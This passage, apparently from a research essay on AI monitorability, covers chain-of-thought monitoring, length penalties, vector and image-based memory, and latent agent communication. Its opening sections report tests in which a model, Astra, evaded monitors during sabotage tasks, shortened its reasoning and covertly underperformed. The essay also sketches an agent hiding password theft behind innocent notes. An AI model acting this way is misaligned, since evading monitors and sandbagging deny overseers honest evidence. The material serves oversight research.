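The chains are about equally long, so Astra's habit of writing less can't by itself explain the difference. Astra may still have needed less of each chain to solve the problem, which would have made it easier to follow an odd instruction about style. Korbak also reported that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

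OpenAI then ran tests that gave Astra a reason to hide what it was doing. In one kind of test, OpenAI gave the model a coding task and a sabotage task, and told it to complete the sabotage without a monitor noticing, sometimes with a step-by-step guide. In one test with a guide, Astra completed the sabotage nearly every time. It reliably evaded a monitor that read only its chain, until the chains reached roughly 10,000 tokens. Without a guide, Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol did, but still not often. Monitors that could also see the model's actions were much harder to evade, and OpenAI uses such monitors in practice.

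Astra sometimes tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew there was one, which Sol did not do. It could shorten its chains disproportionately, leaving little for the monitor to read. OpenAI also told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test and hide this from a monitor looking for it, and Astra succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. This is a particular problem because a model that only gets some answers wrong may reveal little through its actions.

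Astra did much worse at hiding work it needed to write down. When OpenAI gave it a maths problem to solve secretly alongside another task, a monitor with access to the chain and the actions always detected it. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and that successful evasion is therefore mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

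That limit may constrain models less than it seems to. The monitor was looking specifically for an irrelevant maths task, and maths is unusually hard to do without writing. In other tasks, a model could write down the useful parts and leave out their purpose. For example, an agent that meant to steal passwords could make detailed notes in its chain on where a program keeps its settings. The notes would help with the theft without revealing it, because an honest agent fixing a bug might need the same ones.

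OpenAI's tests also suggested that a simple instruction wouldn't fix the problem. Astra's hacking was harder to detect when it was prompted to be less monitorable than when it was prompted to be more monitorable, but the prompt to be more monitorable didn't make hacking any easier to detect than it normally was.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) couldn't complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, so most of these findings come from OpenAI alone. AISI's later, broader assessment of leading models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it began tracking them in May. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from AISI's pre-release tests. Astra is an extreme case,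 but AISI's findings suggest the trend doesn't depend on one company's possible use of loops.

### Why the cause is uncertain

OpenAI's researchers don't think architecture is the main reason for Astra's lower monitorability. Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence and ruled out direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026) gives a more detailed account in *An Alien Mind*. Reasoning models now work in complicated environments, where their reasoning mixes with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so keeping the chain of thought free of training pressure is getting harder. Models are also becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning.

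Raschka also thinks looping is the wrong explanation. A stronger model makes fewer errors and rechecks its work less often, so it needs fewer tokens to reason. According to 华尔街见闻's account of his argument, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody has called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

This is a good explanation for shorter chains, but it doesn't explain why Astra controls chains of the same length so much better than Sol, or why Astra's medical rationales remained hard to monitor regardless of length. A short chain also gives a monitor less evidence, even if the chain is short for an innocent reason.

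Astra's control improved during reinforcement learning, while its architecture presumably stayed the same, so loops alone can't explain the improvement. Loops might still have contributed, for example by letting the model solve more of the problem without writing it out and use the chain for something else. Other possible causes include training data that describes how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and accidental pressure on the chain of the kind Anthropic has acknowledged in its own training.

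The most convincing test would be to train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with loops and one without, and run the monitorability tests on both. If Astra is looped and its number of loops can be changed, OpenAI could also run it with fewer loops and see whether the chains grow longer again. Without such a comparison, the timing of the report and the fall in monitorability suggest a connection but don't establish one.

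If OpenAI is right about the cause, the problem will probably be harder to fix, because a developer can remove loops from its next design but can't remove general ability and still have a better model.

### Text prediction and silent reasoning

OpenAI followed up on the question with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), whose authors include Pachocki. The paper studies how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models affect no-CoT capability (what a model can do when it has to answer without written reasoning) and control over the chain, as in the March tests.

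They found that capability without a chain of thought improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining). Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is about 2.8, as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

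Models that predict text better will plausibly do more silent reasoning, because people often write down a conclusion without showing how they reached it. A textbook may give the answer to an exercise with no working, and a programmer may write a correct line of code with no explanation. To predict such text well, a model has to do some of the missing work within a single forward pass. Pretraining therefore rewards silent reasoning, even if the developers don't want it.

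draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together evidence that the pattern is consistent. Models whose base versions have lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought after their later training, and draganover wants every leading developer to publish its figures for both. Changes in architecture can add to the effect.

This correlation can't show how much each factor contributes. Developers usually lower perplexity by using more parameters, data or layers, and any of these might improve silent reasoning by itself. The correlation also fits gradual progress more easily than a jump as large as the one the UK institute measured between Sol and Astra. Better prediction could explain the whole jump only if Astra's base model had improved by an unusual amount.

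The finding on reinforcement learning qualifies OpenAI's March report, in which more of this training went with less control over the chain. The kind of training may explain the change. The sharp drop in March came from a small open model whose reinforcement learning covered only maths, where it doesn't matter how the chain is written. An agent trained to write to people and other agents gets a lot of practice in adjusting its writing to its readers, and that skill may carry over to its chain. Model-generated data could have a similar effect if it includes reasoning that a developer has selected or edited, because the model then learns to produce chains that look a certain way.

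OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could do an hour's work silently might still write everything down, and one that can write in lower case on request might not be inclined to deceive anyone. But silent ability weakens the necessity part of the argument for monitoring, and control over what it writes makes it easier for a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains as they get more intelligent.

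### Rewarding shorter chains

Developers pay for every token a model writes, so they have an obvious reason to train it to be brief. The simplest method is a length penalty during reinforcement learning:

reward = *c* − λ × *n*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.0001, a correct answer scores 0.7 after 3,000 tokens and 0.9 after 1,000.

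Even a small penalty on length can have a large effect. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, the model tries each question several times. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model gets an easy question right in all four attempts, using 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens. Without a penalty, every attempt earns 1 and the model learns nothing from the question. With the penalty, the attempts earn 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, so the model can still learn from a question it has mastered, but only to write less. After the division, the shortest attempt scores +1.34 and the longest −1.34. A penalty one tenth the size would produce the same scores.

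*Shorten After You're Right* (2026) describes a gentler length penalty. It applies only after accuracy in training has started to improve steadily, and only to answers that are longer than the shortest correct answer by more than a set margin. If the shortest correct answer took 800 tokens and the margin were 200, an answer of 950 tokens would not be penalised. On logic problems, this reduced the average length over the course of training by 40% while performance rose by 14 points. On maths problems, it reduced length by 33% with no loss of performance.

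These savings are easy to justify if only accuracy matters. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that researchers have judged compressed reasoning almost entirely by accuracy, but a model can stay accurate while becoming less trustworthy in other ways. For monitoring, it matters which parts of the reasoning the model drops. Dropping repetition and polite filler loses little, but a length penalty rewards the model equally for dropping a sentence about a hint or a shortcut, as long as the answer stays correct.

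Evidence on this is mixed. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths with a length penalty, then gave them multiple-choice questions containing hints. Contrary to earlier work, the chains became more faithful after the training. The researchers also saw some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing that worried them much. The penalty applied only to the maths training, so it never directly rewarded the models for leaving a hint out. A developer that penalised length across all its training might get a different result.

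Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found evidence that tight limits on reasoning leave out information. When they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the models mentioned hints far more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. They argue that many chains that researchers have labelled unfaithful are merely incomplete, because a short text can't include everything that influenced the answer. Their results concern limits set when a model is used, which a user can lift by allowing more tokens. A length penalty in training changes the model permanently, so the model may stay brief even when it is allowed more tokens.

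Training can compress chains of thought enough to make a model harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used such a model to test a method for making compressed chains informative again.

A fair test also has to separate what a model has learned to omit from what it had no room for. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 60% of its long chains, and the mention is equally likely to come anywhere in the text. Cutting every chain in half would leave the mention in about 30% of them. If the model is then trained to write chains of that length and mentions the hint in 15% of them, it has learned to leave the hint out. If it mentions the hint in 45%, it has kept more of the relevant material than expected at that length.

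Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) address a similar problem, warning that a shorter chain may only mean that the model stopped sooner. They ran 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro with and without pressure to be brief, then compared the runs at matching points in the reasoning. To apply the pressure, they gave Qwen3-14B a prompt stating a token limit and used the effort settings that two of OpenAI's open models had been trained with.

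Longer reasoning isn't always better for a monitor either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that letting models write at greater length during training may hold back improvements in monitorability, even when performance improves. Training on very hard problems also brought hardly any gain in monitorability compared with training on problems of medium difficulty. Removing a length penalty could therefore produce longer reasoning without helping a monitor catch more.

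## Context and memory stored as vectors

An agent that works for days has to keep track of what it has read, and this older text soon takes up most of its memory. For example, a company might give an agent a 100-page contract. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, so the contract would be about 42,700 tokens. A model with 60 layers might cache 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. The KV cache for the contract would then take up about 10.5 gigabytes, and the model would have to read it for every token it wrote.

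Engineers can replace the contract's tokens with a smaller set of vectors, which saves working memory while the model runs. The company could then delete the original text, but that would free only about 200 kilobytes of storage. If the original is deleted, the reason is more likely to be a privacy rule, or software that discards old context by default, than a need to save space.

### Gist tokens and learned compressors

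A gist token is an extra token that stands for the passage before it. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) places gist tokens at the end of each sentence, so "The sun was shining brightly." might be followed by two of them. Other designs space them evenly. In the standard version described in *UniGist* (2025), one gist token follows every *r* ordinary tokens. With *r* = 8, a chunk of 2,048 tokens gains 256 gist tokens. After processing the chunk, the model keeps only the keys and values of the gist tokens.

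During training, later tokens can attend to a passage's gist tokens but not to the passage itself, and the model still has to predict what comes next. It therefore learns to store in the gist tokens whatever helps with prediction, which may not include every date or sum. *UniGist* tries to address this failure on details in typical gist compression.

In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) compress the text with a separate encoder with 0.6 billion parameters. The encoder pools its hidden states for every 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector. A small adapter resizes the vectors to fit the main model, which has 4 billion parameters and reads them in place of the tokens. The contract would shrink to about 10,700 vectors at 4 tokens per vector and 2,700 at 16.

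The researchers trained each version on nearly 400 billion tokens. The training texts alternated between compressed and ordinary stretches, and training scored the model only on its predictions of the ordinary tokens. The model also had to repeat a compressed document word for word, which pushed the encoder to keep fine details. They trained the adapter first, then the encoder, and finally the main model as well, because training everything together from the start gave worse results.

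The resulting models balanced accuracy, speed and memory better than the KV-cache methods they were compared with. They could also compress their own reasoning while solving problems, which cut peak cache use on the full MATH test set by a factor of up to 7.9 with almost no loss of accuracy. The model still writes each step in words before the encoder compresses it, so a monitor can read the reasoning as it appears, and the developer can save it.

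### Compressing the KV cache

Other methods shrink the cache directly. The simplest delete entries that seem unimportant because they are old or get little attention. *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (2026) contrasts these with methods such as Cartridges, which build a small new cache for each document.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training*, take the second approach. They train the small cache to imitate the full one, which takes more than copying the most important entries. When a model looks back at a document, it compares a query vector *q* with each cached key *k*ᵢ to get a score *s*ᵢ. It then averages the cached values *v*ᵢ:

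output = Σ exp(*s*ᵢ) × *v*ᵢ / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ)

The sum in the denominator, called the normaliser, determines how much weight the document gets when the context also contains other text. If one new entry replaces 32 equally relevant ones and has the same score as each of them, it contributes only a thirty-second as much to the normaliser as they did together. The output may be right while the document is alone in the context, but once a user adds a question, the model will give the document too little weight.

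Chen and colleagues therefore first fit the small cache to both the output and the logarithm of the normaliser. They then adjust the entire small cache, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model's predictions match those it makes with the full cache. The training uses only generic prompts about the document, so the small cache can't be fitted to the test questions in advance.

On one of the tests in RULER, a benchmark that requires models to use fine details from long texts, the method scored 96.7% at 32-fold compression, while a competing method, KVZip+, scored 40.0%. At that ratio, the contract would take up about 1,300 cache positions.

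The drawback is that every document needs its own training. Li and colleagues estimate that Cartridges takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips to make a good cache for an 8-billion-parameter model. That could be worthwhile for a contract that people consult every day, but hardly for one they consult only once.

### Recovering the text

How a vector was made largely determines whether the original words can be recovered from it. Badger (2026) found in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that the vectors of ordinary language models contain relatively little information about their input, however much data and computation went into training. By contrast, models trained to regenerate their input could store it almost perfectly.

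But the cramming experiments showed that a vector that works well for reciting a text may work poorly for answering questions about it. A compressor for contracts must support both, which is presumably why Li and colleagues mixed repetition with ordinary prediction. Accurate answers about a document therefore don't prove that the document can be recovered from the vector.

### Writing context into the weights

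Test-time training continues to train a model on the text it is currently reading. After each piece of text *x*ₜ, the model updates some of its weights *W*:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η × ∇ℓ(*W*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here ℓ measures how badly the model predicted the text, ∇ℓ gives the direction of weight change that would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The compression ratio grows with the length of the text, because a 1,000-page contract changes the same number of weights as a 100-page one.

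*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) adds a form of meta-learning. During the original training, the model practises updating its weights on each text, as it would in use, and the developers adjust its starting weights so that it predicts well after those updates. The paper compares the method to human memory, which keeps what matters and leaves out many details. That may work well for absorbing years of experience, but a court case over a contract can depend on the details.

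*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes observations into "fast weights" that the model uses when processing later tokens, and *GradMem* (2026) uses similar updates to write context into memory vectors. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) describes methods that train a temporary add-on to the weights so that the original text can be discarded. According to the paper, these methods often make a model lose its general ability to follow instructions, and the stored context can't easily be moved elsewhere.

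A more cautious design keeps the text's cache unchanged. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), the model reads the whole text once and stores its keys and values. It then trains on short random passages, updating only the weights that produce its queries. The model gets better at searching the text, and everything it finds still comes from a cache computed from the text.

### When the vector is the only copy

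Anyone with the contract and the model's weights can recreate an ordinary KV cache by running the model again, apart from small rounding differences. If the agent reports that the contract caps liability at £250,000, anyone who doubts it can check the contract. The same is true of a compressed version as long as the original contract still exists.

Li and colleagues built an agent that takes advantage of this by skimming a highly compressed text and calling a tool to expand the passages it needs. The training data included 150,000 artificial examples in which a model used such a tool to read back legal documents and contracts. But the tool cannot return the original text of a contract if the company has deleted it.

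An investigator could then ask the model to write out the contract from its vectors. The result would probably look convincing, because a language model can produce standard clauses without the vectors. The mistakes would tend to be in details it couldn't guess, such as names, sums and unusual exceptions. If the contract contained 60 such details and the model recovered each with the 96.7% accuracy from the RULER test, about two would be wrong, and the investigator couldn't tell which two from the text alone. Real contracts might be easier or harder than the benchmark.

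Deleting the original also makes it harder to assign blame. If the agent pays a supplier ten times too much, the compressor may have lost a digit, the agent may have misread a correct memory, or the agent may have overpaid deliberately and falsely claimed it was a mistake. With the original, an investigator could at least check what the contract said and compress it again to see whether a digit is lost.

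Keeping the contract doesn't help an overseer check vectors that the model composed itself. After reading the contract, an agent might store a vector that represents both its view that the supplier is likely to default and a plan for getting out of the deal. Nobody can check a text reconstruction of that vector against the original text, because there never was any. An overseer would need the same tools as for continuous thoughts, and those have worked best on school arithmetic.

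### Memories built on memories

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a memory bank where an AI can freely read and write either text or its own internal activations. The difference between the two kinds of memory grows each time the AI builds a new memory from an old one.

The 60-layer model used earlier to illustrate NLS depth needs at most about 5,160 steps for a single pass. Suppose it works on the contract over 50 sessions, each time reading the previous session's vector and writing a new one. By the last session, the memory can depend on 50 × 5,160 = 258,000 steps without any intermediate result being written in words. If the model kept written notes instead, the figure would stay at 5,160. A misreading of one clause in session 3 could affect the agent's decisions in session 40, and a monitor that read every word the agent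 wrote might never find the source of the error.

Whether a vector memory creates such a chain depends on where the vectors re-enter the model. AutoCompressors, which *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) lists among the early designs, take summary vectors from the last layer and feed them back as input with the next chunk of text. If the contract is split into 21 chunks, the final summary can depend on 21 passes in a row, or about 108,000 steps. Activation Beacon instead stores the keys and values of each layer, as an ordinary cache does, so the depth should stay close to that of one pass. Kwai's design also avoids summaries of summaries, because it compresses each token only once.

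Li and colleagues' encoder reads only text, so it adds at most the depth of one encoder pass, even when the text is the model's own reasoning. By this measure, heavy compression of readable text is much less worrying than a small vector that the model keeps rewriting.

Test-time training can also create a chain, because a weight update can carry information from the model's last layer back to its first. Redwood Research therefore counts updates made while a model works on a task as opaque computation. It might exempt the simplest version, in which the model is trained only to predict text, because that model isn't trained to make its updates useful for later reasoning.

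Redwood wouldn't exempt the meta-learned version, in which training backpropagates through many updates and directly rewards the model for storing whatever will help it later. Redwood still considers this much less bad than full recurrence, unless the updates are extremely frequent.

### Agents that exchange vectors

A monitor can read the messages that AI agents write to each other. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists communication between agents as one of four places where overseers can look for evidence, along with internal activations, chains of thought and actions. Several research groups are trying to replace written messages with something faster.

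*Beyond tokens* sorts the methods by what an agent sends, which may be blended token vectors, hidden states or a KV cache. A cache lets the receiver continue as if it had read everything the sender read. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a system that joins two caches by placing the sender's cache after the receiver's own instructions at every layer and renumbering the positions to form one sequence. The experiments used only agents running the same model, because vectors from different models might not match.

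*KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent accuracy gains over text on maths, common-sense and programming tests, without extra training. It also cites a method that sends only 10% to 20% of the cached positions. KITE, from *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), sends the cache from only one layer.

A cache must be converted before a different model can use it. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained an adapter that translates one model's cache for another and sends a summary of the information the receiver lacks. When both models had the same context, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than an earlier 956-megabyte adapter. When their contexts differed, the method improved exact matches with the correct answer by 23% and was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text. Rossi and colleagues describe these as early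 experiments.

How much information an overseer loses depends on what is in the cache. If the sender only read and wrote text, and the company saved that text, anyone with the model can rebuild the cache. But LatentMAS also sends the keys and values from the sender's latent reasoning, which has no transcript. Interlat sends final hidden states. If ten agents like the 60-layer model passed hidden states down a line, up to 51,600 steps could separate the first agent's input from the last agent's answer, with no words in between. An investigator who caught the last agent doing something harmful might be unable to tell which of the ten had suggested it.

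Someone could also tamper with a cache as it passes between agents. *KVMARK* proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks if the cache is altered. This could show that the cache arrived intact, but an intact cache can still contain bad advice. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies that problem by dividing the evidence for a question among several agents, making some of them malicious, and comparing cache exchange with text exchange. Its review found that earlier work mostly studied cooperative agents and focused on capability and efficiency. Some designs send text alongside the vectors to keep more control, but a monitor that reads only the text can't verify that the vectors match it.

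### The UK AI Security Institute's assessment

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines memory architectures as one of five sources of evidence about AI systems. The report, which draws partly on interviews with 25 experts, notes that current systems store memories and communicate in text, which helps oversight. Future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions.

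The report rates each way oversight could get worse by likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. Severity runs from low to extremely high, the grade for problems that would substantially compromise a source of evidence with no clear fallback. Taylor's summary covers only the problems with the highest likelihood or severity, including changes to memory and learning. The ratings don't apply to systems far beyond human ability.

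The Institute is concerned about weight updates between sessions, which Redwood's measure of depth leaves out as ordinary training. Both positions are reasonable, because depth measures how much a model can reason without words, while an auditor also needs to know which model is running. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' corrections. After six months, its weights differ from those the developer evaluated. A safety test from before release may no longer be a good guide to its behavior, even if its reasoning is perfectly readable.

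Taylor advises developers to keep memory in text where possible, and to save enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

### Use in deployed systems

Most of these methods still seem to be at the research stage. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes memory features as already widely used and changes to weights after deployment as still under research. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up and reads it in its context, and its weights stay the same. Many products also use vector databases, but the software usually uses the vector to find a piece of text, which the model then reads.

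A start-up called Engram wants to go further and put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. This describes what the founders are building and isn't evidence of how well it works.

Li and colleagues report that KV cache compression is not widely adopted in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running models. One obstacle is that many compression methods delete different entries in different layers, while these programs are designed for a cache of the same length throughout. Encoders that turn text into vectors work with both programs, so they could spread faster if developers find them accurate enough.

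Much less is known about closed services. Companies that run their own software can use a storage method before vLLM supports it, and they don't have to tell customers how they store old context.

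## Text stored and reasoned over as images

Many current models accept images as well as text, and a picture of a page can take up far less of a model's context than the words printed on it. Replacing text with pictures to save space is called optical compression. A person can open and read a picture, unlike a memory vector, so this method seems to save space without losing oversight. Whether it does depends on what the pictures are for. Some systems turn old text into pictures, and others do the same with a model's written reasoning. A third group uses pictures only in training, and its models produce none when they run.

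### From a page to vision tokens

A program typesets the text on a page and saves the page as an image. A vision encoder then cuts the image into small squares called patches, turns each patch into a vector and merges neighbouring vectors. The language model takes in the merged vectors, called vision tokens, in place of the vectors for words.

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes an encoder built for this purpose at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 4,096 patches, each 16 pixels square. The first part of the encoder lets patches exchange information only with their neighbours, to limit computation. Two layers then reduce the number of patches by a factor of 16, to 256 vision tokens, and the last part lets all 256 exchange information. A page of 640 by 640 pixels yields 100 vision tokens, and one of 512 by 512 yields 64. The number of tokens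 depends on the size of the image, not the number of words in it, so smaller type means more compression.

The researchers tested how much text survives by having a small language model write out 100 English pages from the pages' vision tokens. The table gives some of the results.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Accuracy with 100 vision tokens | Accuracy with 64 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
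| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% (6.7× compression) | 96.5% (10.5×) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 96.8% (9.7×) | 85.9% (15.1×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% (12.6×) | 59.1% (19.7×) |

Accuracy was about 97% at tenfold compression and about 60% at twentyfold, though the twentyfold figure is based on four pages. The true figures are probably a little higher, because the scoring counted some formatting differences as errors. The researchers attribute the decline to the more complicated layouts of long documents and to blurring.

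Wei and colleagues suggest that blurring could be useful. An agent could keep shrinking the images of its older context, so that the text used fewer tokens and became fainter with age, like human memory. But a rule from the agent's first day, such as a ban on contacting customers directly, might fade until the agent could no longer read it. A monitor working from the original text would wrongly treat the rule as still readable to the agent.

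### What compression does to details

An average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), cited by Ge (2026) in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, presents evidence that DeepSeek-OCR relies heavily on its knowledge of which words usually follow which. It also tested the model on long stories and found that accuracy had collapsed by the time each image held about 8,500 text tokens, whatever the image size. As with text rebuilt from memory vectors, the details most at risk are those a model can't guess from the context, such as account numbers.

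*Glyph* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads long documents as images. The paper left one task out of its tests because the task required copying long random identifiers, and even the strongest image-reading models of the time often confused characters or put them in the wrong order.

Glyph's main idea is to search for good rendering settings, including font, type size, line spacing, page size and resolution. The search starts with varied combinations of settings. A program renders test documents with each combination, then measures how accurately the model answers questions about them and how many tokens the images save. A language model analyzes the results and proposes changes and new combinations, and the best candidates go into the next round. At similar compression, the settings found this way averaged 45.6 across three benchmarks, compared with 43.6 for settings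 chosen by hand and 40.9 for random ones. The search does not take into account how easily people can read the pages, although a person can enlarge them.

On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, Glyph scored 50.6 with about 3.3 times fewer tokens, while the text model Qwen3-8B scored 47.5. The novel *Jane Eyre* shrinks from about 240,000 text tokens to 80,000 vision tokens, which fit in a context of 128,000. On RULER, the test of fine details, Qwen3-8B scored 87.3% from text, while Glyph scored 72.2% at 72 dots per inch, with average compression of 4.0. Glyph's score rose to 91.2% at 96 dots per inch and 94.7% at 120, but compression fell to 2.2 and 1.2 respectively. Images can evidently match text on such details, but with much less compression.

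### An agent's history as pictures

In *AgentOCR*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to agents, whose records of past actions and results grow with every step. The system keeps this history as text in a buffer outside the model and renders it as an image for the agent to read before each decision. It also splits the history into segments and stores an image of each, so it doesn't have to render repeated passages again.

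The agent sets the resolution of the images that store its history. With each action, it outputs a compression factor *c*, and the system divides the height and width of the next image by √*c*. If *c* is 4, a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 512 by 512 and uses a quarter as many vision tokens. During training, the agent gets a small bonus proportional to ln(*c*) only if it completes the task. The bonus applies in one of every five training rounds, because applying it in every round could make the agent compress too aggressively.

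AgentOCR kept more than 95% of a text-based agent's performance on simulated household tasks and questions that required web-style searches, while using less than half as many tokens. A monitor can still read everything in the text buffer, but it also needs the compression factor at each step to determine what the agent could see.

In *RAGOCR* (Yu, Zhong and Zou, 2026), a separate model makes a similar choice for documents retrieved by a search. It shrinks those that don't look relevant to the question and keeps the rest sharp. The system beat standard retrieval by more than 15% in accuracy with an eighth as many input tokens. But if the compressor wrongly shrank a document containing an important warning, the log would show that the main model had received the warning, even if the text was too blurred to read.

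### Reasoning turned into pictures

Images can also replace a model's earlier reasoning. In *Optical Reasoning*, Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed the explicit answers from written solutions and typeset the rest as compact images. For each solution, a program tried different text widths and type sizes within a limit on vision tokens, and favoured layouts that filled the page without becoming too cramped. Five models then answered from the question and the image, with their reasoning modes switched off.

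In seven of the twenty combinations of model and language benchmark, the model scored at least as well with images as with text and used an average of 28.6% fewer reasoning tokens. In the other thirteen, the best image setting scored an average of 2.7 percentage points lower than text and used 20% fewer tokens. Most of the solutions came from existing datasets, so the main results show how well models use reasoning they are given and are weaker evidence of whether they could work this way from start to finish.

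The saving comes when a model reads the reasoning back. The text still has to be written before a program can typeset it, and if the model writes it, a monitor can read it at that point. Bian and colleagues describe an earlier system, VTC-R1, that works in this way, rendering a model's previous reasoning as images and returning them to the model. Because the model writes every step in words, the design adds little opaque serial depth beyond the layers of the vision encoder.

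Bian and colleagues also tried a version in which an image generator redraws the reasoning as panels of diagrams, labels and equations. These panels are a weaker record because the generator might leave out a condition or draw an arrow that the original reasoning doesn't support, and a reviewer would need the text to notice.

### Pictures that exist only in training

A picture of reasoning can also serve as a model for latent vectors to imitate. As Bian and colleagues describe it, Render-of-Thought renders written reasoning as images in order to train latent reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReGuLaR*, give a detailed account of a similar method. They split a written solution into sentences, render each sentence as an image and pass the image through DeepSeek-OCR's encoder. A small trainable network, the adapter, resizes the result:

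target for step *k* = adapter(encoder(image of sentence *k*))

Training pulls the model's *k*th latent vector towards this target. It also requires the words of the sentence to be predictable from that vector, and the right answer to be predictable from all the vectors together. After training, the model takes a question as text, produces its latent vectors and writes an answer, without generating or processing any images.

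With Llama 3.2 1B, ReGuLaR averaged 45.6% on four sets of school maths problems using about three latent vectors per problem, while Coconut averaged 26.6% using six. The comparison probably understates the older methods, because one of them, CODI, scored only 13.3% on the main test, far below what its developers had reported for school maths with a Llama model of the same size. In a more extreme version, the researchers rendered each whole solution as one image and trained the model to reason in a single vector. An 8-billion-parameter Llama then solved 13.9% of competition problems, which is too low for practical use.

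ReGuLaR's answers have no pictures behind them for an overseer to inspect. The training pictures show solutions to other problems, and to read the vectors behind a new answer, an overseer would need the same decoding tools as for any other continuous thoughts.

The video model in *VTI-CoT* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes its reasoning as text, but training also makes a block of its hidden states match an encoded picture that combines reasoning steps with video frames. A monitor can read the text but can't confirm that the hidden block contains the same reasoning. The training examples are also slightly suspect as records of reasoning, because the language model that wrote them already had the answers.

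### Whether a readable picture makes a decision auditable

Even when a system keeps its pictures, looking at them may not be enough to audit the agent's decisions. The agent acts on vision tokens, which may have lost a detail that a person can see clearly in the picture.

Suppose a contract limits any single payment to £38,500, and an agent stores the contract as an image. On the original page, each digit is 10 pixels wide and 16 tall. The agent chooses a compression factor of 4, so the digits shrink to 5 by 8 pixels, and the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 are only a pixel or two wide. The agent misreads the limit as £88,500 and pays an invoice for £61,200. In its chain of thought, it writes only that the invoice is "within the limit".

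A reviewer opens the archived page, sees £38,500 and concludes that the agent knowingly broke the rule. If the chain of thought had included £88,500, a monitor with the original text could have caught the mistake before the payment. A monitor that read the same small image might have misread the limit in the same way, particularly if it was the same model as the agent.

The archive therefore needs the image at the exact size the agent received, and the version of the encoder that processed it. An investigator could then ask the agent to transcribe the page. A transcript containing £88,500 would support the explanation that the agent misread the limit, but a correct transcript wouldn't rule it out. Ge had Qwen3.8-27B transcribe articles from images, and it recovered 98.7% of the words. Yet the model didn't always use evidence it could transcribe. It answered some questions wrongly from the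 images that it had answered correctly from text, though its transcripts contained 93.3% of the relevant sentences for those questions nearly intact. The figure was about the same, 94.8%, for questions it answered correctly both ways.

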